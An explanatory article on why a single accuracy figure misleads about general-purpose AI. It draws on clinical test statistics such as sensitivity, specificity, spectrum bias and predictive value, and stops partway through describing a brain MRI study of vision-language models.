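# Why a single accuracy number misleads about the reliability of general-purpose AI

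## What does an accuracy figure measure?

In AI evaluation, accuracy is the share of graded answers that count as correct on a stated set of queries. Developers quote it when they release a model, buyers use it to choose between products, and sellers use it in advertising. One company, for example, claimed 98 percent accuracy for its detector of AI-written text. The figure is easiest to interpret when a product does one job, but people also use it to describe general-purpose AI systems, which accept tasks of almost any kind. These include chatbots and agents built on a large language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to produce more). A chatbot's reported accuracy of 93 percent means that its next answer has a 93 percent chance of being right only under conditions that seldom hold, though a user may well assume that it always does. Clinical epidemiologists, who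 study disease and medical tests in groups of patients, met the same difficulty with diagnostic tests, and much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from them.

### How a benchmark produces a score

Many published accuracy figures for language models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grading rule, used to score and compare models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. The evaluator selects the items, scores the model's answer to each one, and aggregates the scores into a single number. The standard accuracy metric uses every item, scores each answer 1 or 0, and takes the mean, so easy and hard items count equally. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects, has about 16,000 questions according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), so a model's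 MMLU score is the mean of about 16,000 ones and zeros.

An accuracy figure depends partly on the evaluators' choices. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the nine countries and the European Union that make up the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists decisions about which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses. More reasoning effort generally raises performance, and two companies that host the same model may serve it with materially different capabilities. A score therefore measures a model under particular settings. According to the guide, mean accuracy is useful for headline comparisons but insufficient on its own.

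Scoring is simplest for multiple-choice questions. Open-ended questions have many acceptable answers, so evaluators often have a second language model grade each answer against a written list of criteria. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) does this for 615 questions and reports two scores for the same answers, the average share of criteria that an answer meets and the share of answers that meet every criterion. An answer that meets nine of ten criteria adds 0.9 to the first total and nothing to the second. Even multiple-choice scores can depend heavily on the grading method. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one model scored 45.7 percent or 86.6 percent on the same cybersecurity benchmark, depending on which of two methods evaluators used to determine its choice. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual metrics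 for summaries and translations score each item on a scale rather than marking it right or wrong. Plain accuracy therefore leaves out two common uses of chatbots.

A mean accuracy score can also stand for two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the population of questions similar to them. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample of that population. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even the questions in the wider population need not resemble anyone's actual work.

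### Accuracy as a weighted average

Suppose that a benchmark has N questions of several kinds, with n_k questions of kind k, and that the model answers c_k of those correctly. Its accuracy is the total number correct divided by N. Grouping that total by kind gives

A = Σ c_k / N = Σ (n_k / N) · (c_k / n_k) = Σ w_k · a_k

where w_k is the share of queries of kind k and a_k is the accuracy on that kind. The shares add up to 1, and together they describe the query distribution, the mix of questions that people put to the system.

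Suppose two groups of users have the same model, which correctly answers 99 percent of easy queries, 90 percent of medium ones and 60 percent of hard ones.

| Kind of query | Accuracy on that kind | Share in first mix | Adds to score | Share in second mix | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 70% | 69.3 | 20% | 19.8 |
| Middling | 90% | 20% | 18.0 | 30% | 27.0 |
| Hard | 60% | 10% | 6.0 | 50% | 30.0 |
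| Overall | | 100% | **93.3%** | 100% | **76.8%** |

The model has the same accuracy on each kind of query for both groups, so the whole 16.5-point gap comes from the difference in their mix of queries. Even in the first mix, where only a tenth of queries are hard, those queries account for 4.0 of the 6.7 errors per hundred answers. Other mixes could put the overall figure anywhere between 60 and 99 percent. The mix would have no effect on that figure only if the model were equally accurate on every kind of query.

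In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) apply the same weighted mean to real benchmarks. They imagine a biology test in which most questions come from one branch, so a model good only at that branch would score as if it knew biology broadly. Across 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models, they found large differences in how evenly performance was spread. When they removed some questions from over-represented groups, accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, shifted substantially, often by a statistically significant amount, while accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed comparatively stable. Because they formed the groups from the models' own response patterns, the shifts are evidence that weighting matters on some benchmarks but do not predict what any given user would see.

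Within a single benchmark, the weight of each kind of question often depends on how many the writers happened to collect. Averaging several benchmarks makes the choice of weights explicit. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a paper on small models that run on personal devices, sorts 20 benchmarks into six categories and counts each category equally, so four knowledge benchmarks together count as much as two in mathematics. In the statistical model of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves essentially doubles its weight, even though the questions stay the same. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes its own task weights as "not uniquely correct", which is surely true of any such weights, because they can be correct only for a particular use.

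Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, imagines a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres long. But someone walking across spends 20 percent of the distance on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The spans represent the gaps between tasks that a model has mastered, and Gans concludes that users run into a model's weak areas more often than a simple average would suggest. This conclusion depends on his assumption that users' tasks are spread evenly across the whole range of possible tasks. People who mostly ask common, well-covered questions would run into weak areas less often, and a benchmark full of hard questions could understate the model's reliability for them.

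### The two-by-two table of a diagnostic test

Researchers who evaluate medical tests typically report performance separately for people with and without the disease. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting standard for such studies, defines the index test as the test under evaluation and the target condition as the disease or condition it should detect. The reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether a patient has that condition, such as a biopsy. In an AI benchmark, the answer key serves as the reference standard.

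Comparing the index test with the reference standard sorts patients into four cells, which *From blue November to broader diagnosis* labels a to d. Here are invented counts for 1,000 patients.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test positive** | a = 180 (true positives) | b = 40 (false positives) | 220 |
| **Test negative** | c = 20 (false negatives) | d = 760 (true negatives) | 780 |
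| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

All the basic measures come from these cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all tested cases that have the condition | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| Sensitivity | Share of cases with the condition that the test flags as positive | 180 / 200 = 90% |
| Specificity | Share of cases without the condition that the test reports as negative | 760 / 800 = 95% |
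| Positive predictive value | Share of positive results that are right | 180 / 220 = 81.8% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of negative results that are right | 760 / 780 = 97.4% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | Sensitivity / (1 − specificity) | 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | (1 − sensitivity) / specificity | 0.10 / 0.95 = 0.11 |
| Accuracy | Share of all results that are right | 940 / 1,000 = 94% |

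Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients who test positive, while positive predictive value is the share of positive results that come from ill patients. A patient who has tested positive needs the predictive value, because they want to know how likely they are to be ill. In this example, the test detects 90 percent of ill patients, but nearly one in five positive results is a false alarm.

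The likelihood ratios connect the two. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that multiplying the odds of disease before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. Before the test the odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25. A positive result raises them to 0.25 × 18 = 4.5, which is a probability of 4.5 / 5.5 = 81.8 percent, the same positive predictive value as before. Predictive value therefore changes with prevalence. Bossuyt and colleagues add that sensitivity and specificity can also vary from one group of patients to another. Usher-Smith and colleagues call this variation the spectrum effect, and other writers call it spectrum bias.

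Overall accuracy in the table is again a weighted average, here of sensitivity and specificity, with weights set by prevalence: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 95% = 94%. *Evaluating Models*, a course chapter on clinical prediction, gives an extreme example. If one patient in a thousand has pancreatic cancer, a useless model that predicts "no cancer" every time is 99.9 percent accurate, with a specificity of 100 percent and a sensitivity of zero.

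### Why a general-purpose system is harder to summarise

Researchers have to specify several things before a medical accuracy figure has a definite meaning. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues, 2025) names the population, the target condition, the index test, the accuracy measure and the handling of events that interfere with the test. It applies these to a CT scan for lung cancer in patients whom doctors already suspect of having the disease. Readers of the resulting sensitivity figure know what the test was for and who took it.

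A chatbot has no fixed task. One person uses it to debug software and another to ask about a tax deadline, and NIST (2026) notes that requirements and evaluation methods can vary significantly from one AI application to another. A chatbot also has no fixed population of users. A hospital can describe the patients it sends for a scan, but a chatbot's users may include schoolchildren and lawyers, who ask different things in different words, and the mix changes as people find new uses.

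A chatbot's errors are also harder to count than a cancer scan's. A scan that yields a result can be wrong in two ways, by raising a false alarm or missing a tumour. A chatbot can invent a source, leave out a warning, get a calculation wrong or refuse a reasonable request. Most of its answers are neither "positive" nor "negative", so the system as a whole has no single sensitivity or specificity. Those medical measures do apply directly when the chatbot is used to answer a yes-or-no question with a checkable answer, such as whether a contract contains a termination clause.

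Interfering events have a counterpart in language model testing too. In the CT example, Fierenz and colleagues would let researchers accept a scan blurred by coughing, or count a scan as positive if shortness of breath forced the patient to stop. Each rule changes what the study measures. With language models, the counterparts include refusals and replies that the grading program cannot read. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* warns that "accuracy" may be calculated over all questions in one task and over only the valid answers in another. If a model gives 80 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 unreadable ones, its accuracy is 80 percent under the first rule and 88.9 percent under the second.

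### What an average leaves out

A reader cannot tell from an accuracy figure alone which queries it covers, what errors the model made, or which answers deserve trust. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that aggregate metrics and lack of access to results limit understanding of AI systems. With the result for every question, a reader could regroup the questions and see where the model fails. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* makes this case and supports it with an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 items. Question-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks.

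Accuracy gives every failure the same weight, so returning a result in the wrong format lowers the score as much as deleting a production database. Both examples come from Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Trust depends partly on whether failures follow a pattern. An agent that always succeeds on the same seven tasks out of ten and an agent that has a 70 percent chance on each task both average 70 percent. A user can learn which three tasks to withhold from the first agent, but the second is equally likely to fail on any of the ten. NIST found a milder version of this contrast in real data. A group of models averaged roughly 83 percent both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems,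 their results for any one question were more consistent, and more of the variation was between questions.

Users need conditional reliability, which is the chance that an answer is right given something they can observe, such as the kind of query or the system's stated confidence. Positive predictive value is the medical equivalent, where the observation is the test result. In the three-kind example, a user who recognises a hard query should expect 60 percent accuracy, whatever the headline figure. The system may offer little help in recognising hard queries. The Princeton researchers found that most agents could not tell the tasks they would complete correctly from those they would fail, though the newest models in their analysis date from late 2025. Gans uses his bridge example to show why this knowledge matters. It would be foolish to cross the bridge blind, but a walker who can see the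 supports can still get some use from it by crossing the 2-metre spans and avoiding the 8-metre ones.

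## Why does a medical test's accuracy change with the patients tested?

A medical test's predictive value changes with prevalence, and its sensitivity and specificity also depend on which patients take it. Many doctors and researchers took sensitivity and specificity to be fixed properties of the test, which one study could measure and every clinic could then use.

### The history of the idea

The statistician Jacob Yerushalmy introduced the terms sensitivity and specificity in 1947, while studying how much radiologists differ in reading the same X-rays. By the 1970s they were standard. Feinstein (1975), in *Clinical biostatistics XXXI*, attributes their popularity to "statistical constancy". Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have the condition, and specificity only from patients who do not, so a researcher who recruits more of either kind should get the same two figures. In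 the earlier table of 1,000 patients, doubling the number without the condition would give about 80 false positives and 1,520 true negatives. Sensitivity would still be 90 percent and specificity 95 percent, but positive predictive value would drop from 81.8 to 69.2 percent. Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017), in *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, trace the belief in fixed values to an influential article by Ledley and Lusted on probabilistic reasoning in medicine. After that article, many writers assumed that sensitivity and specificity depended only on the biology of the disease and how the test worked.

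The arithmetic is sound as long as the extra patients resemble those already in the table. Feinstein objected that the clinical make-up of the groups matters as well as their size. He imagined researchers trying out a cancer test that actually detects malnutrition. They test it on hospital patients with advanced cancer, who are often malnourished, and on healthy technicians and secretaries, who are not, so it appears excellent. Once doctors start to use it, it misses cancer in well-nourished patients and raises false alarms in malnourished people who have had a stroke or have chronic heart disease.

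In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why so many tests had proved valueless after an optimistic start. They found two recurring faults in the studies they reviewed. Some researchers had studied too narrow a range of diseased and healthy patients. Others had let knowledge of the test result influence the final diagnosis, or knowledge of the diagnosis influence how they read the test. Their two examples were the blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, which doctors had hoped would reveal cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, which doctors had hoped would reveal bacterial infection.

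According to Usher-Smith and colleagues, the 1978 paper never used the phrase "spectrum bias". Later writers coined it from the discussion of patient spectrum and applied it to any variation between subgroups. *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?* (Mulherin and Miller, 2002) proposed "spectrum effect" instead. The two terms are most useful with separate meanings. A spectrum effect is a real difference in a test's sensitivity or specificity between groups of patients, and spectrum bias is the error of assuming that figures from one range of patients hold for another.

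### How a threshold produces the effect

Doctors diagnose many diseases by drawing a line on a continuous scale. In one example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a person has diabetes if their true fasting glucose is at least 7.0 millimoles per litre. A laboratory cannot observe this true value, X. It gets a measurement, Z, which differs from X by some error, and the patient is misdiagnosed whenever X and Z fall on opposite sides of the line. A small error can cause this if X is just above or below 7.0, but if X is far from 7.0, the error would have to be very large.

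Suppose that the errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 (an invented figure).

| True glucose | Has diabetes? | Chance of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | No | 0.1% |
| 6.8 | No | 34% |
| 7.2 | Yes | 34% |
| 8.5 | Yes | 0.1% |

Suppose two groups of people with diabetes take this test. In a hospital clinic, 80 percent of them have a true value of 8.5 and 20 percent have 7.2, so sensitivity is 0.8 × 99.9% + 0.2 × 65.5% = 93 percent. In a general practice, 20 percent have 8.5 and 80 percent have 7.2, so sensitivity is 72 percent. The laboratory, measurement error and threshold are the same in both places.

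Sensitivity is therefore a weighted average, like a benchmark's accuracy score, and the weights are the shares of diseased patients at each level of severity. Specificity is the same kind of average over people without the disease. Willis (2008) complains in *Spectrum bias* that studies tend to report these averages across broad populations, when a general practitioner usually needs the figure for the patient's subgroup.

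Besides the threshold, accuracy varies because many tests measure something that only tends to accompany the disease. Barton and colleagues suppose that 80 percent of people with rheumatoid arthritis carry an antibody called rheumatoid factor. A test that detected the antibody perfectly would have a sensitivity of 80 percent for the disease. But in juvenile arthritis the antibody is more common in patients who fell ill at a later age, so the test would miss more of those who fell ill younger. They conclude that "the sensitivity of test T for disease M" is an incomplete description without "in group g". Specificity similarly depends on what other conditions the patients have. B-type natriuretic peptide, a hormone that helps doctors diagnose heart failure, can also be high in kidney failure, so a clinic with many kidney patients will see more false alarms.

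A test's sensitivity and specificity would stay constant across groups of patients if the test were perfect, or if every diseased patient had the same chance of a missed diagnosis and every healthy patient had the same chance of a false alarm. Few tests come close to meeting either condition.

A change in patients' average severity tends to move a test's sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions, while removing borderline cases raises both, as Usher-Smith and colleagues showed with simulations. In one simulation, they shifted the whole population toward greater severity but kept the threshold for disease fixed. More people then had the disease, and those who had it lay further above the threshold, so sensitivity rose. People without the disease lay closer to the threshold, so specificity fell. Each figure varied by about 30 percent over the simulated range of prevalence. In the other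 simulation, the population had two peaks in severity, with few people near the threshold, and both figures were high. When 20 percent of people had the disease, sensitivity and specificity were 85 and 95 percent in the single-peak population and 98 and 99 percent in the two-peak one.

### Studies of clear-cut cases

Researchers often remove the borderline cases without meaning to. In a case-control study, they separately recruit people known to have the disease and people known not to have it. The textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* points out that such a study does not begin with patients whose condition is unknown, so it tends to select people whose diagnosis is clearer than it would be in practice. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe the groups as "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of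 the healthy".

Lijmer and others reviewed 184 studies and found that case-control designs overestimated diagnostic performance threefold. A threefold overestimate makes sense only on a scale of odds. If sensitivity and specificity are both 80 percent, the diagnostic odds ratio (the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one) is 16. Tripling it to 48 would raise both figures to about 87 percent and cut the errors by more than a third.

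Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical family doctor who is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. In one report, which compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 orthopaedic patients, the test had a sensitivity and specificity of 97 percent each. If a tenth of the doctor's own patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result would then mean a 78 percent chance of infection. In a second report, from the general population, sensitivity was 72 percent and specificity 92 percent, which would lower that chance to 50 percent. If the doctor relied on the first report, he would prescribe many more useless antibiotics than he expected.

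Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, produced the bias deliberately. They used blood samples from randomly selected residents of Tirschenreuth, a German county with many early Covid-19 infections. They compared commercial and in-house antibody tests on 856 of these samples with a neutralization assay, which measures how far a sample can be diluted and still block the virus. The assay was the reference standard, and a value of 20 or more counted as positive. The researchers weighted the results to represent all 4,185 participants with complete data. Then they deleted the 241 samples with values between 1 and 100 and repeated the analysis on the remaining 615.

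| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, clear-cut samples | Specificity, all samples | Specificity, clear-cut samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche spike | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Roche nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| In-house IgG | 89.2% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

With the intermediate samples removed, the YHLO test appeared to miss about 4 percent of positive samples instead of 15 percent. Specificity hardly changed because it was already close to 100 percent. The inflated figures resembled those the tests' developers had published. Early developers had relied largely on samples from patients with symptoms, some of them in hospital, and on blood taken before the pandemic. The resemblance suggests that this choice of samples inflated their figures too, but does not prove it. The researchers fixed the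 deletion rule in advance and ran the analysis once, so they did not search for the cut-off with the most dramatic effect. Some of the disagreement among the intermediate samples may come from errors in the neutralization assay, which is as prone to error near its threshold as any other test.

### The Mayo Clinic experiment

In a similar experiment, Tseng, Shelly-Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence*, trained neural networks to detect severe aortic stenosis from an electrocardiogram (ECG). Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. They had records for 258,607 Mayo Clinic patients who had also had an ultrasound scan of the heart, which supplied the reference diagnosis. About 2.6 percent had severe stenosis.

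The researchers built two models. The whole-spectrum model had to distinguish severe stenosis from everything else, including mild and moderate stenosis. For the extreme-spectrum model, they removed patients with mild or moderate stenosis and those with certain other valve problems, so it only had to separate severe cases from people with none of these conditions. They compared the models by sensitivity, specificity and the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it.

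| Model | Patients in the test | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-spectrum | Whole range | 80% | 81% | 0.87 |
| Extreme-spectrum | Extremes only | 84% | 84% | 0.91 |
| Extreme-spectrum | Whole range | 83% | 73% | 0.86 |

Anyone who read only the middle row would expect 16 false alarms for every hundred patients without severe stenosis, but there were 27 in the full range of patients. Sensitivity barely changed, which makes sense because the severe cases were much the same in both tests, while the patients without severe disease differed. Two checks support this explanation. When the researchers applied the whole-spectrum model to the extreme group, its AUC did not fall, so the drop did not come simply from moving a model to another set of patients. When they reduced the whole-spectrum data to the size of the extreme-spectrum data, the AUC was still 0.87.

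Patients with mild and moderate stenosis can explain only part of the fall in specificity, because they made up less than a tenth of the test patients without severe stenosis. If the model had flagged every one of them and kept a specificity of 84 percent on the rest, its overall specificity would still have been about 76 percent. The actual figure was 73 percent. The rest of the fall probably came from patients with other valve disease. Feinstein wanted such patients in every evaluation because they have a different illness that resembles the one being tested for.

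Tseng and colleagues say the effect may be modest and think the model could still be clinically useful. The Mayo Clinic had licensed the technology to a stethoscope company, and three of the researchers stood to gain from the agreement. Tseng and colleagues also say that their results may not apply to other diseases, kinds of data or machine learning methods, and that nobody had yet established spectrum bias in other fields of AI.

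The size of the bias varies a great deal. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* (2025), a case-control study, reported an AUC of 0.941 but gave 0.69 to 0.79 as a more realistic range for an emergency department. That range came from subtracting 0.15 to 0.25, based on earlier reviews. At the Mayo Clinic, the measured loss was 0.05. No standard correction will convert a figure from clear-cut cases into one for ordinary patients, and the sepsis study's correction is an estimate that a new study would have to test.

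### Evidence from ordinary studies

In *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) excluded case-control studies and still found the effect. They collected 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests from 552 meta-analyses in the Cochrane Database, a library of systematic reviews of medical evidence. Within each meta-analysis, they sorted the studies into four groups by how common the disease was among the patients. They then compared the odds of a correct result in the other three groups with those in the lowest-prevalence group, adjusting for the type of test, the medical specialty, the setting and the risk of bias.

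Odds ratios are hard to picture, so the table below also shows what they would mean for a hypothetical test with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity in the lowest-prevalence group.

| Prevalence group | Odds ratio, sensitivity | Sensitivity of the example test | Odds ratio, specificity | Specificity of the example test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1 | 80% | 1 | 90% |
| Second quarter | 1.17 | 82% | 0.74 | 87% |
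| Third quarter | 1.32 | 84% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Highest quarter | 1.47 | 85% | 0.47 | 81% |

The 95 percent confidence intervals for the highest quarter were 1.37 to 1.58 for sensitivity and 0.44 to 0.51 for specificity, so chance is unlikely to explain the results. For the example test, the false alarm rate nearly doubles, from 10 to 19 percent. Leeflang and others reached a similar finding on specificity in an earlier analysis of 23 meta-analyses, but they found no consistent pattern for sensitivity. Murad and colleagues suggest that this analysis was too small to show one.

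Usher-Smith and her colleagues obtained the same pattern by moving a whole population up the scale. A specialist clinic sees a higher proportion of people with the disease than a family doctor does, and its patients tend to be sicker because other doctors have already sent home the people who were easy to rule out. On this account, prevalence is a rough sign of who is taking the test and does not itself change the test. Other explanations remain possible because these are associations between studies. Researchers in high-prevalence settings may have set the threshold for disease differently, and an imperfect reference standard can make a test's apparent accuracy vary with prevalence. The reviews are little help in choosing between these explanations, since only 14 of the 92 discussed the spectrum of patients and 7 compared results by prevalence.

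A test's accuracy can also differ between groups with similar prevalence. In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) studied *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that infects the stomach, in people with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. A genetic test, their reference standard, found the infection in 98.1 percent of the Portuguese and 93.1 percent of the Mozambicans. The study evaluated an older method, in which a pathologist looks for the bacteria in stained tissue under a microscope. This method detected 100 of 104 infections in the Portuguese group, a sensitivity of 96.2 percent, and 63 of 95 in the Mozambican group, a sensitivity of 66.3 percent.

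The same two experienced pathologists examined the samples from both countries, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the lower sensitivity in Mozambique. The researchers attribute it to the sparse bacteria in many of the Mozambican infections. Among patients who tested positive by both methods, 20.6 percent of the Mozambicans had only a mild density of bacteria, against 5.0 percent of the Portuguese. That comparison leaves out the infections that the pathologists missed, where the bacteria may have been even sparser. Earlier treatment could also have thinned the bacteria, but sensitivity in Mozambique was 66.1 percent among patients who reported no earlier treatment to eradicate them. The groups also differed in other ways. The Portuguese were mostly male shipyard workers and the Mozambicans were hospital outpatients, and the laboratories prepared the samples for the genetic test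 differently. The researchers argue that if the genetic test missed infections in Mozambique, the microscope's true sensitivity there would be even lower.

### When the effect becomes a bias

Variation in a test's sensitivity and specificity between groups of patients matters to a patient only if it changes what a test result means. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) bases its definitions on this, following earlier work by Goehring and others. It calls the variation a spectrum effect, which leads to spectrum bias when the likelihood ratios also differ between groups, because a doctor who used the overall ratio would then calculate the wrong probability of disease after the test.

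They applied the distinction to the cervical smear test in 1,781 women, some attending for routine screening and others referred after an abnormal smear. The reference standard was colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, followed by a biopsy if anything looked abnormal.

| Setting | Women | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
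| Screening | 1,320 | 5% | 70% | 94% | 12.3 |
| Referral clinic | 461 | 62% | 93% | 60% | 2.3 |

Pooling the two groups gives a positive likelihood ratio of about 8.7, which is wrong for both. A doctor in the referral clinic who used it would put a woman's chance of disease after a positive smear at about 93 percent, while the clinic's own ratio gives 79 percent. In screening, the pooled ratio gives an estimate that is too low, 33 percent instead of the true figure of about 40 percent.

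Part of this gap came from how the smears were read, not from differences between the women. The figures come from routine readings, in which the pathologist could know the patient's history. When two pathologists read the same smears without that knowledge and settled any disagreements, specificity in the referral clinic rose from 60 to 77 percent, and setting no longer had a separate effect on the likelihood ratios in the regression model. Pathologists who expect disease seem to find more of it. This is the other fault that Ransohoff and Feinstein described in 1978, and in a simple comparison of subgroups it can easily be mistaken for a difference between patients.

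The distinction is not clean, because sensitivity and specificity together determine both likelihood ratios and vice versa, so a change in either accuracy figure must change at least one ratio. For example, if sensitivity falls from 90 to 72 percent while specificity rises from 95 to 96 percent, the positive likelihood ratio stays at 18 but the negative one rises from 0.11 to 0.29. A positive result then means the same as before, but a negative result is much less reassuring. An effect "without bias" can therefore only mean that one kind of result keeps its meaning, or that the change is too small to matter or to detect. In the routine readings, Elie and Coste classed age as a spectrum effect only, although the raw positive likelihood ratios were 11.7 for women under 35 and 6.8 for older women.

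Some writers object to the word "bias" and prefer "spectrum effect" because, as Pavlou and colleagues note, an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. On this view, the Mozambican figure of 66.3 percent is no more biased than the Portuguese 96.2 percent, since each describes its own patients. The mistake would be to use the Portuguese figure to plan a survey in Maputo. Likewise, a hospital that uses a scan only on patients with obvious symptoms may be better served by a study of such patients than by a broader one.

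The objection is right about studies of groups that doctors actually meet. It is a weaker defense of a study that compares people with advanced cancer to healthy secretaries, because no clinic needs to tell those two groups apart, and the resulting figure is valid for a population that exists only in the study. Feinstein proposed that researchers include at least four kinds of people: patients with the disease but no symptoms, patients with its full variety of symptoms, people whose similar symptoms have another cause, and people with other diseases that affect the same part of the body or disturb it in a similar way. He also wanted separate sensitivity and specificity figures for people who come for screening and people whose doctor already suspects the disease.

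## Why does predictive value depend on prevalence?

Even if a test had the same sensitivity and specificity in every clinic, its positive results would be more reliable where the disease is more common. False positives come only from people without the disease, so the share of positive results that are wrong grows as such people make up more of those tested.

### Bayes' rule and the 90 percent test

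Let p be the prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The chance that a randomly chosen patient has the disease and tests positive is Se × p. The chance that the patient does not have it and tests positive anyway is (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). Every positive result is one or the other, so the share of positive results that are right is

PPV = Se·p / [Se·p + (1 − Sp)·(1 − p)]

This is Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The same steps give the negative predictive value:

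NPV = Sp·(1 − p) / [Sp·(1 − p) + (1 − Se)·p]

Suppose that 1,000 people take a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent.

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 98.8% | 90% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8.3% | 99.9% | 90% |

The test is right 900 times in 1,000 in every row, but a positive result means a nine-in-ten chance of disease in the first row and a one-in-twelve chance in the last. Accuracy is constant here only because sensitivity and specificity are equal. Eisenberg's *Accuracy and predictive values in clinical decisionmaking* explains that when they differ, accuracy moves between them as prevalence changes. If specificity is higher, a test becomes more accurate as the disease becomes rarer, even though its positive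 results become less reliable.

A more sensitive test would hardly raise the predictive value in the bottom row. If it found all ten ill people, there would still be 99 false alarms, and the predictive value would be 9.2 percent. Raising specificity from 90 to 99 percent instead would cut the false alarms to about ten and raise the predictive value to 48 percent.

The calculation is easier in odds. The positive likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by nine at any prevalence. At a prevalence of 50 percent, the odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, a 90 percent probability of disease. At 10 percent, they go from 1:9 to 1:1, a probability of 50 percent, and at 1 percent, from 1:99 to 1:11, a probability of about 8 percent. For 90 percent of positive results to be correct at a prevalence of 1 percent, the likelihood ratio would have to be 891, which at 90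 percent sensitivity requires a specificity of 99.9 percent. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies this reasoning to tools that flag defendants as at high risk of violence. Major studies of such tools typically report the area under the curve but rarely the predictive value at the threshold that courts use.

*Diagnostic tests 2* (Altman and Bland, 1994) gives the example of a liver scan. Of 263 abnormal results, 231 (88 percent) were correct, and three-quarters of the patients had a diseased liver. In a clinic where only a quarter of patients had a diseased liver, 45 percent of abnormal results would be correct, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

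### The brain MRI study

In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) studied whether the confidence an AI model states when reading brain scans can show which of its answers to accept, and how much this depends on the patients. They tested eight vision-language models, which take an image with a written question and reply in words. Each model saw one slice of an MRI scan, chose whether it showed a tumor or gross abnormality, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

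Of the 3,888 slices, 1,206 came from 150 patients after treatment for glioma, a type of brain tumor, and 2,682 came from 100 healthy volunteers. The patients' scans had outlines marking tumor and changes due to treatment. A slice counted as positive if the outlined area was at least 25 square millimetres, and 840 of the patients' slices, or 70 percent, met this threshold. The researchers counted every volunteer's slice as negative, though no expert had read each one.

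None of the models did the task well. The best model's sensitivity and specificity among the patients averaged 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One model found only 4 percent of the lesions. MedGemma-4B, a model adapted for medicine, missed more than half of them, though its stated confidence averaged 95 percent.

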